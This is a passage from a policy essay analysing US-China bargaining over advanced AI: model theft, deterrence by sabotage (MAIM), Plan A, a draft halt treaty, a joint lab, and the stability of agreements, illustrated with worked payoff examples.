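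American strategists are considering theft too. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The US government would struggle to persuade China that stealing AI is unacceptable while American analysts are giving this advice.

A follower that can steal the leader's models has less to gain from a plan like Plan A, which offers it published research in return for accepting limits. The leader can make stealing less attractive by improving its security. But tight security also hides how close the leader is to superintelligence, and a frightened rival may assume it is about to get there. Arnold points out that the spying a state needs to monitor a rival is much the same as the spying it needs to overtake one. A leader that wants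 to reassure its rival would need some form of inspection that shows how close it is to superintelligence without giving away its research.

### Stalling

A follower can also open negotiations and prolong them. This helps it most if the leader slows down while they talk. Suppose China is seven months behind, the leader works at half speed during the talks, and China continues at full speed. China gains half a month for every month of talks and draws level after 14 months. If Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, China would slow down too. At three-quarters of its former speed, it would need 28 months to catch up.

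If the leader does not slow down, talks alone do not close the gap, though they may delay new export controls. The leader can protect itself by slowing only when the follower does, or by setting a date after which it will speed up again. Neither is foolproof, because a government that is stalling behaves much like one negotiating carefully over national survival.

### The case for deterrence by sabotage

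The best-known argument about sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and perhaps overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too.
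2. Its rivals can't rely on a promise that it will use the AI peacefully, because once it dominates them nobody can hold it to that promise.
3. They would therefore rather disable the project than wait. They can start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, move up to physical attacks on data centres.
4. They are able to do this because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide, and on a fragile supply of chips. Protecting all of it would take the leader a lot of time and money, which would slow it down.
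5. The leader foresees all this and decides that a bid for dominance isn't worth making.

Each state threatens the other in this way, so neither races for sole control. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will lead to cooperation. States that already watch and threaten each other's projects may prefer to replace some of the spying with agreed inspections, and they will have a way to enforce any agreement.

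Under MAD, a state strikes back after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it strikes first because it believes its rival is about to become too powerful. The argument for MAIM therefore depends on states recognising the danger early enough to act, without often seeing danger where there is none. It also depends on the target responding to sabotage by backing down or negotiating rather than going to war.

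*Superintelligence Strategy* includes several measures meant to make these assumptions more realistic. States would discuss in advance which projects they could not tolerate, agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid fortifying their data centres so heavily that a rival would see it as preparation for a breakout.

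### Is the threat believable?

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States leading and China making the threats, and estimates a probability for each:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
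| If so, America backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, which is a rough personal estimate. It may understate the chance that deterrence works, because the second claim covers only attacks that happen and leaves out cases where the threat alone keeps America from racing.

James Fearon's essay for Perry World House casts doubt on the first claim. He argues that AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in a first strike, because no one could test the strike beforehand and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers and keep its command systems off networks. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it in. So the loser of the AI race would be weaker than the winner but could still deter an invasion. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have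 much less reason to risk an attack or accept an intrusive plan.

Mueller accepts much of this but notes that what leaders believe matters more than whether they are right. Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 partly because they saw no tolerable future without war, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they expected a decisive defeat in AI.

On the second claim, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that even a cyberattack could be very dangerous for China, because America's 2018 nuclear posture review left open nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they recall that the United States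 risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a visible intelligence explosion might provoke a similar response.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change with circumstances, and point to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as an example of pre-emption. The comparison is weak on the most important point, since Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A better reason to believe the threat is that an attacker can start small. A state that begins with minor sabotage shows it is serious without risking everything at once, and leaves time for talks before the next step.

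The follower also has an advantage in an exchange of sabotage. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly accept a loss to inflict a larger one on its opponent. If the two countries wrecked each other's AI industries, the leader would lose more, so to deter sabotage it would have to threaten something worse than a response in kind. This imbalance makes the follower's threat more believable, but also makes escalation more likely.

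A further objection, from Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in 2025, is that the leader loses its programme whether it stops because of the threat or carries on and the follower attacks, so it might as well carry on. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis likewise doubts that sabotage would harm a determined racer enough to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still be useful if they target the most dangerous methods, because the racer will then prefer safer ones. The racer will also have to spend money on protection, which slows it down.

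This reply is reasonable, but it works only if the leader can keep something by complying. If the follower threatens to attack unless the leader gives up advanced AI altogether, the leader has no reason to comply. The leader can go on building and selling other systems if the follower demands only that it not hand its research over to AIs. Threats therefore support a shared limit better than a full halt.

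### What if a state misreads its rival?

Under MAIM, the clearest signal to attack would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research with no human involvement. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach this in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already have begun, because AI engineering now relies so heavily on coding agents. There may be no clear point at which research becomes fully automatic.

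Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can work without a precise threshold. They point out that no country has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid, although none knows exactly how much damage would trigger a nuclear response. Their example shows that a vague threat can prevent an extreme act, but racing for AI consists mostly of ordinary research and investment. A vague threat against those activities leaves both sides guessing whether an attack is coming.

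Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with Abecassis about speed. Abecassis worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier trigger if those projections prove wrong. An earlier trigger would give a state more time to react, but would also make it more likely to attack a project that was never going to threaten it.

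Arnold objects that states will often be wrong about what they see. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms and training methods, which are harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in two American administrations. An unusually large chip order might be for a superintelligence project or a national cloud service.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that the rival is making a bid for superintelligence. Suppose also that intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of years without one. An alarm would then have only a 32 percent chance of being real, so a state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 83 percent.

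Secrecy makes the problem worse. A follower has a reason to look stronger than it is to get better terms, while a state close to superintelligence has a reason to look weaker to avoid sabotage. Arnold expects states to spread false information to hide their progress. Each side may then reason that its rival is hiding something, that the rival suspects the same of it, and that whoever strikes first will do better. Mazarr and the other RAND critics call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

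Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, because states feared being overtaken before anyone proposed a doctrine. But if sabotage counts as legitimate self-defence, states can more easily justify attacking on weak evidence. The inspections and the talks about red lines contribute most to making MAIM safer, and both need a good deal of cooperation before the threats can be stable.

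Wildeford and Delaney object that a victim of sabotage may not know who attacked it. Sabotage can still slow the leader down in that case, but it is a poor way to get a deal, because a leader that does not know who attacked it does not know whose terms to meet.

### From a threat to an offer, or to a war

A simple example shows how a threat can lead to either result. Suppose two states have 100 points to divide if they stay at peace. If the leader dominates, it gets all 100, and if neither dominates, each gets 50. In a war, each loses 200. The follower can launch an attack that has a 10 percent chance of starting a war. If there is no war, the attack has a 60 percent chance of stopping the leader.

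| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Leader races, follower does nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Leader races, follower attacks | 43 | 7 |
| Both accept a plan that keeps them level | 50 | 50 |

The follower does better by attacking than by doing nothing, so its threat is credible. A leader that understands this compares a deal with the 43 it would get if the follower attacked, and should be willing to give up to 57. The follower should accept anything above 7. The threat therefore gives the leader a reason to offer terms, but those terms could leave the follower with very little.

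If the chance of war rises above 13 percent, attacking becomes worse for the follower than doing nothing, so its threat to attack is a bluff. The leader can raise the chance that far by promising massive retaliation. It can also make the attack less likely to succeed by spreading out and protecting its data centres.

The chance to follow cheaply also weakens the follower's threat to attack. Suppose the follower thinks it has an even chance of catching up after losing the race. It then expects 25 from doing nothing and only 16 from attacking, so it won't attack. It will also want at least 25 from any deal, while a leader that sees the same odds expects 75 without one, so no division of the points makes both better off. They could then bargain only over the danger of losing control, which the example leaves out.

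War can follow if the leader does not believe a real threat. The leader loses 7 if it offers the follower 7, and loses 57 if it refuses and the follower attacks. So a leader that thinks the chance of an attack is below about 12 percent will refuse, and a follower whose threat was real will then attack. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, which might lead Washington to dismiss a serious one.

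Even a leader that believes the threat may find it hard to give in. Wildeford and Delaney warn that opponents at home could portray a deal as surrender to blackmail. Delaney suggests an American government could instead say it was slowing down because of its own worries about safety. China might make that easier by accepting limits too. Delaney expects the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

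A promise of future restraint may not satisfy the follower either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. The leader could respond by leaving its data centres exposed, so that the follower could still attack if the leader broke its word. Mueller points out that this conflicts with protecting the data centres from attack. It would also be difficult in the United States, which has a great many data centres, most of them owned by private companies.

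A plan between Washington and Beijing would not remove every threat. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the best models. Unlike China, Russia can't expect to catch up, so a deal that excludes it might frighten it more than a race in which the US and China hold each other back.

### Living without a deal

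Some RAND researchers would rather make attacks pointless than threaten them. Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and prepare their societies for AI-related disasters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States build up its resilience and defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

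Mazarr's case depends on the belief that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance gives one side absolute power. If so, both sides can wait and neither needs to attack. They would also feel less pressure to limit AI development. Resilience could therefore prevent a war but do little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI, although Mazarr does include work on alignment and control.

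The quality of the follower's alternatives also depends on the problem it is trying to solve. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) considers five problems: powerful new weapons, shifts in the balance of power, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and general instability. It finds that the two countries have strong incentives to compete, but that both could gain from cooperating in some areas.

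Stealing the leader's models may help China with the first two problems by narrowing the gap between the countries. But it doesn't stop a terrorist from using AI to make a pathogen, and another copy of a dangerous model may make that easier. Fearon thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in containing such weapons, as the Americans and Soviets did in preventing the spread of nuclear arms, though monitoring biological research would be much harder. China might therefore agree to restrict what AI can do for terrorists while refusing any limit on how fast it catches up.

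## What terms could both sides accept?

China would limit how fast it catches up only if the United States offered something China can't get by racing, copying or stealing. Plan A would let China nearly catch up while both sides keep building. A draft treaty from 2025 would have both stop building, and a third proposal would have them build the best AI together.

### A slow approach to a tie

According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in Plan A's story if governments did nothing. Instead, an American president offers China a deal, and China accepts. Astral Codex Ten explains that the team let the American government make only good decisions but required its rivals to behave believably, even if that meant trying to cheat. China's acceptance is therefore closer to a forecast than the American offer, which shows what the team wants the government to do.

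Publishing research and banning intelligence explosions would let China catch up in knowledge. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that labs should disclose "everything but the model weights". Each government would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no global regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of Kokotajlo's interview, published for 80,000 Hours.

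China would gain compute as well as knowledge. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), the plan projects that the United States' share of the world's compute will fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent and everyone else's from 12 to 45 percent. The American advantage over China would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one.

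Economic growth could open a new gap even between countries with equally good AI. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 percent a year and a Chinese one growing by 100 percent. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be nine times as large after ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, and caps each country's growth at one doubling a year.

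China's best reason to sign is that an enforced tie favours the side that is losing. Astral Codex Ten adds that the Chinese government has worries like the American ones: AI is moving too fast, it is disrupting society, and it may threaten everyone's survival. But these shared worries don't explain why China would accept terms that the United States might refuse. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States has a significant lead in 2029 and enough extra compute to widen it, so by accepting a tie China would give up only a victory it had little chance of winning.

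The plan also has to reward both sides for staying in it. According to Astral Codex Ten, a deal that did nothing for fifty years would probably fall apart. START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. In Plan A, both sides instead put AIs as good as top human experts to work on alignment, medicine and most other problems. Other countries join in return for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

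The team does not expect all this to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Friedman cites a roughly 48 percent chance, from the team's analysis, that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

### A halt that either side can prolong

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so neither country could train another model on that scale. Both could keep using their existing models.

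The treaty would also ban research into better algorithms. Such research has cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match an existing model after five years with less than half a percent of the original computation, so a cap on training would soon do little to limit ability. In one respect, the ban would hurt China more than the United States, because it would also cover designs that need fewer chips, and a country short of chips has more to gain from those.

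In return, China would get an equal say. The United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would need consensus to approve anything. Each could also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day, though that body's director could change the limits for 30 days in an emergency. Since loosening the limits would require both governments' approval, China could block any restart that seemed likely to end in an American victory.

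Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also list losses to industry and financial markets, and the risk that inspections will leak secrets. But American companies would keep the models they had already trained, and no Chinese company could legally train a new one on the same scale, so American models might stay ahead for some time. The United States would mainly give up the chance to extend its lead and reach superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

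In their view, even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade both governments to halt.

### A laboratory with two owners

If the United States and China jointly owned the leading AI laboratory, neither would have to catch up with the other. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that disarmament suits nuclear weapons better than AI. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on something more useful, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines, inventions and wealth. AI is also much easier to share, since copying a model costs almost nothing. The two countries could promise to give each other every new model, but either might keep its best one secret and hand over a worse one.

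Goldstein and Salib propose merging two of the most successful labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and having both governments put their AI investment into the joint lab. If that lab stays the best in the world, neither government needs to fear a secret project elsewhere. Each country would get its own version of the same base model and about half of the computing power for running it. Splitting the computing power matters because a country with 10,000 times less of it could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies of the model.

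Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, suggest that a joint lab could have an American and a Chinese chief executive, and that the two countries could share profits and control equally. It would resemble CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments fund together, though CERN's discoveries do not determine which countries dominate others. The American government would also have to keep other American companies from overtaking the joint lab, which would be hard while Google and Anthropic were free to compete with it.

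| | Plan A | Draft treaty | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the follower gains | Research, compute and near-parity | An end to the leader's advance, and a veto | Half of the best lab |
| What the leader gives up | Secrecy and most of its compute advantage | The chance to extend its lead | Sole control of the best models |
| What happens to AI development | It continues under a rising ceiling | It stops, perhaps for decades | It continues at the frontier |
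| What happens if the governments disagree | They bargain case by case | The existing limits stay | No rule for breaking ties |

A developer that is well ahead would give up the most by joining the lab, since it would trade a large advantage for an equal share. Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line should call the race off. They wrote soon after R1 appeared, when many Americans thought China had caught up. Their argument is weaker if the United States is still some way ahead.

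### How much would the leader give away?

Roussel and colleagues do not work out which terms both sides would accept, so the figures below are a new calculation from their formulas. The settings are the same as before (W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.2), and C is again the cost of losing control.

If both race, the leader expects 0.749 − 0.15C and the follower expects 0.101 − 0.15C. If both take full precautions under a plan, one of them is certain to win safely, so they have a total of 1 to divide. They can do this by agreeing how close the follower may come to the leader, which changes each side's chance of winning, or by promising each other a share of the benefits.

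At C = 1, the leader will insist on at least the 0.60 it expects from racing, which leaves at most 0.40 for the follower. Any share is better for the follower than racing. Many deals are therefore better than racing for both sides, and the two sides disagree over how to divide the gain.

A plan that gives both sides equal chances is worth 0.5 to each. As explained earlier, a leader with C above 1.35 is frightened enough to hold back even if the follower races, and it then expects 0.622 − 0.057C. It therefore prefers equal chances only if C is above about 2.16. The threshold drops to about 1.66 only if the leader can commit itself to racing if the talks fail, because the alternative to equal chances is then a mutual race.

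| Cost of losing control (C) | Without a deal | Leader's minimum | Follower's minimum | Most the follower can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 1 | Both race | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Only the follower races | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 3 | Only the follower races | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 4 | Neither races | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the follower is so afraid that it holds back without a deal. The leader then has an 88 percent chance of a safe win and no reason to give up any of that chance. So in this example the leader accepts a tie only if C is between about 2.16 and 3.56. More fear helps to produce a tie until the follower is frightened enough to hold back by itself, after which it works against one.

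Suppose the negotiators split the gain from a deal equally, so that each side improves on its no-deal payoff by the same amount. If both sides would otherwise race, the leader gets 0.82 and the follower gets 0.18, whatever the value of C, because the danger lowers both no-deal payoffs equally. If fear would keep the leader from racing but not the follower, the same split gives the follower 0.35, nearly twice as much.

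Plan A gives the follower much more than an equal split of the gain would. Under its figures for 2040, the United States has 64 percent of the two countries' combined compute and China has 36 percent. If shares of compute became shares of the benefits, which is a big assumption, a leader at C = 1 would barely accept, because it would get less than a tenth of the total gain and China would get the rest.

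A deal also carries ongoing burdens, such as letting in foreign inspectors and publishing valuable research. At C = 1, the total gain from a deal is 0.45. If those burdens total more than 0.45 across the two sides, no division of the gain can leave both better off.

### What attracts Beijing may repel Washington

Friedman also argues that verification cannot create a bargaining range if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. In the example, a bargaining range exists at C = 1 but excludes equal chances, so the objection is stronger against a strict tie than against a deal in general.

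A demand for equality on principle would make agreement harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, reports one commentator's view that China might accept equality with the United States but not a deal that enshrines American superiority. Mowshowitz thinks that if this is right, there is probably nothing both sides could sign, because even a wise American government would want a lot in return for equality. At C = 1, the compensation would be about 0.10, a tenth of the value of a safe win. China might be able to provide that through concessions outside AI. Mowshowitz adds that such agreements often look impossible until a crisis makes both sides want one badly enough.

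Washington can also try to extend its lead. In its essay on 2028, Anthropic argues that tighter export controls and measures against distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Suppose such measures doubled the gap in the example to 0.4. At C = 1, the leader would expect 0.91 without a deal and the follower 0.05, so the follower could get at most 0.09 from any agreement the leader would accept. A government with such a lead would have little reason to offer anything like Plan A, though Anthropic says a large lead would help the United States engage with Chinese experts on safety.

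Like Katzke and Futerman, Kokotajlo warns in the interview that winning a superintelligence race could end American democracy, a danger that nuclear weapons never seriously posed. Many Americans should therefore want a deal even if their country is ahead. In the example, if an uncontrolled race made an American victory worth only 0.7 to the American public, the leader's expected payoff without a deal at C = 1 would drop from 0.60 to about 0.38, and equal chances would look attractive.

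But the people who decide may not share the public's interest. Plan A predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which stand to gain the most power without a deal. Friedman adds that a president could not simply order the change. Private companies own the labs and data centres, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

### What if the deal collapses?

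The leader's risk from a failed plan would grow with time, because under Plan A chips keep accumulating while governments hold back the software. Forethought, a research organisation that broadly supports the plan, calculates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

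Plan A tries to prevent this with the exposed data centres and kill switches described earlier. It calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. If one side breaks the deal, the other destroys its data centres, and both lose nearly everything they have built. Each side would still have some chips in storage, in proportion to what it owned before the deal, so the American advantage would return to ten to one.

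This arrangement protects the leader better than the follower. Suppose the United States cheats and its AI pulls ahead. China can destroy the American data centres, but it will lose its own in return and fall back to a tenth of American compute. By then the Americans may have copied their best model to somewhere safe. Forethought doubts that China would retaliate, especially as both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots that make up most of their economies. If China cheats, the United States also suffers a huge economic loss by retaliating, but it regains its old advantage in compute.

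The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) raises the opposite fear, that China might start the destruction to gain an advantage if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. China, in turn, might worry that an unstable American president would start it for no good reason. The essay also contrasts this arrangement with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect incoming missiles. Evidence of a forbidden AI project might instead come from a panel of experts who disagree with one another.

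Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which countries stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. A collapse would then be less dangerous, because there would be less compute to race with. But if the freeze left each country with the compute it had at the start, China's share would stay at about 8 percent. China would still gain from shared research but would lose one of Plan A's main attractions. Such a plan might be easier for Washington to accept but would be harder for Beijing.

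### Who decides when the two governments disagree?

Even if both sides accept the terms, they will later disagree about what is safe. Plan A gives an example set in 2031. A Chinese company finds signs that it could build an AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban, because they judge whether a model is safe by studying it before release, and this one would keep changing afterwards. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and shout. Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

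*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this half a deal because each government can cripple the other's economy, but they have no agreed way to settle a dispute before it comes to that. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, has a dispute system meant to produce different results from those the stronger country could force. Adding such a system to Plan A would probably be difficult, according to the essay, because a tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

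The AI Futures Project replies that its team debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. It argues that muddling through case by case, with all research in the open, would still be a great improvement on the present. That may be true for the world as a whole, but a government deciding whether to sign will also weigh the new danger it would accept. The critic points out that a rival's power to destroy a country's data centres is concrete, while the risk from a runaway AI is vague and uncertain.

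In the interview, Kokotajlo compares the plan to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries had recently been enemies, and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project, yet their staffs stayed in constant contact about who would do what. Under Plan A, hundreds of officials on each side would work together in the same way. The alliance shows that rivals can cooperate closely without much trust. But the wartime allies had no doubt that Germany was dangerous, while the argument in 2031 is about whether a danger exists.

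The draft treaty handles the same problem by keeping the existing limits whenever the two governments can't agree on a change. Plan A could adopt a similar rule and allow no new training method until both governments had approved it. In the 2031 example, the president would not have to threaten anyone, because the method would remain forbidden until American regulators were satisfied. The more cautious government would usually get its way. Either government could also misuse its veto, for instance by blocking a harmless method until the other made a concession on trade.

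### What if China sees no need for a deal?

All these proposals assume that China wants protection from an American victory. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. The critic is unsure whether the American lead will grow, whether eight months would be enough for dominance, and whether Chinese leaders would see defeat coming. A confident and rising country would need to be quite sure that it would otherwise lose before it accepted one of the most invasive agreements in history.

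Kokotajlo replies that if China is catching up, the United States has more reason to want a deal. This holds if both governments agree about who is falling behind, but each might be optimistic about its own position. At C = 1, an American government that expects export controls to double the gap to 0.4 will demand at least 0.91, and a Chinese government that expects to catch up fully will demand at least 0.28. These demands add up to 1.19, but there is only 1 to divide, so the governments can't agree, even though both would be better off with a deal if the gap stayed at 0.2.

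Better information about the gap could make a deal possible, but only if both governments believed it. They would also need similar expectations about the future, and inspections can't show whether export controls will still work in three years.

Plan A expects the Chinese Communist Party to change its mind once it understands what is at stake, but Friedman doubts that understanding would be enough. Chinese leaders might understand the dangers, Friedman argues, and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger international one that exposes their research and restricts their military. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* similarly warns against reading too much into the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. That agreement did not limit China's AI development, and according to the article, China is far less likely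 to accept one that does.

### Starting with smaller bargains

Friedman would begin with much narrower agreements. The two countries could notify each other of certain activities, allow limited access to declared civilian data centres and use the same tests for a few catastrophic abilities. The United States could relax some export controls in return. Each side could take back its concessions or withdraw after a notice period, and a third party would settle disputes. The staged route to the draft treaty would also start with transparency and confidence-building measures.

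Chips are useful to trade in such a bargain because the United States could stop the next shipment if China broke its promises, but it could not take back an algorithm that American labs had published. In return, China could begin by allowing inspections at a few civilian sites and keep its military projects out of the agreement.

But China would keep the chips it had already received, and each shipment would help it catch up. In the example at C = 1, the follower's expected payoff without a deal is −0.05 when the gap is 0.2 and rises to 0.28 when the two are level. China would have less to lose by walking away at each stage, so the United States would have to offer better terms to get it to the next stage.

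## Could either side trust the other to keep the plan?

A bargain that gradually strengthens one side, such as one that compensates China with chips, may not last. Political scientists have long studied bargains like this, mostly to explain wars. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon, who also wrote the 2025 essay on AGI and nuclear weapons discussed earlier, argues that war harms both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He finds essentially two reasons why rational states might fight anyway. They may have reason to misrepresent their strength or resolve, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement.

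### Why a good bargain can fail

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes a state that is strong now but will soon be weak. To keep that state from attacking, its rival must promise it at least as much as it could seize today. But once the rival is stronger, it will want to break that promise. The first state can foresee this, so it attacks while it is still stronger.

Suppose A and B have 100 to share this year and another 100 next year, and A is stronger today. If A fights now, it has an 80 percent chance of taking everything in both years, and each side loses 20 in the war. A then expects 140 and B expects 20. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 150 and B 50. But A can get at most 100 this year, so B would have to give A 50 next year. If B will be strong enough by then to leave A with only 10, A can get at most 110 without fighting, so it fights. If B could only reduce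 A's share to 45, A could still get 145 and would keep the peace. So the two sides can reach a deal if power shifts slowly, but they may not if the shift is large and sudden.

"Fighting" can stand for any action that locks in an advantage, including a rush to build superintelligence. Powell finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks by states that gain from striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. A deal on AI could involve all three. The two sides would be dividing up chips and research, which also determine who will be stronger in the next dispute.

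Rapid AI progress makes the problem worse because power can shift before anyone can respond. Under Plan A, the growing stock of chips could shrink an intelligence explosion to weeks or days, and Forethought points out that anyone who fears a rival will start one in secret is tempted to start one first. The likely winner might sincerely want to promise good behaviour, but *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know such a promise is worthless once one of them dominates. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's 1995 argument to superintelligence and concludes that pre-emptive war is a significant risk before any state finishes building it.

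Fearon's later essay, in the Perry World House collection, gives a reason to think the problem is milder. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. It has also continued its weapons programme despite America's far larger arsenal. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the loser of an AI race keeps its territory and government. In the example, A would be sure of about 45 next year instead of 10, so it could wait.

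This helps only if leaders believe it. It doesn't help with loss of control, since Fearon's essay takes no position on AI systems that act for themselves. Rival companies have no nuclear weapons, but courts can enforce a contract between them if antitrust law permits it.

### When does cheating pay?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a simple model of whether two states would keep an agreement. (The guarantees in the title would come from a security processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or stop it from doing certain things.) Each side gets 1 while both keep the agreement. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and both race. Three numbers then determine whether cheating was worthwhile:

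- U(W) is the value of winning the race safely, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both sides.
- P(W | D) is the chance that the first side to defect wins, if there is no catastrophe. Losing is also worth 0.

A defector gains a chance of winning but gives up the safety that the agreement provided. Keeping the agreement is better, provided the other side keeps it too, when

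U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie's main case uses U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, so cheating is worth 1.35 × P(W | D), where P(W | D) is the defector's chance of winning. The agreement is stable if this value is below 1, which requires a chance of winning below about 74 percent. If inspectors catch cheating early enough to hold that chance to 60 percent, cheating is worth 0.81 and the agreement is stable. If they catch it so late that the chance reaches 80 percent, cheating is worth 1.08 and the agreement fails.

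| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | The agreement is stable if the defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 40% | No limit |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

If P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third in the main case, cheating leaves a side worse off even if it is certain to win. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/U(W), which is correct only when U(W) is 2.) In the last row, no inspection system could save the agreement, because a defector caught immediately would still have about an even chance of winning.

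The value of winning therefore matters a great deal, and nobody can measure it. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued resources in proportion to their amount would put the value between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. If states care most about survival, as Katzke and Futerman assume, the plan would also be easier to keep.

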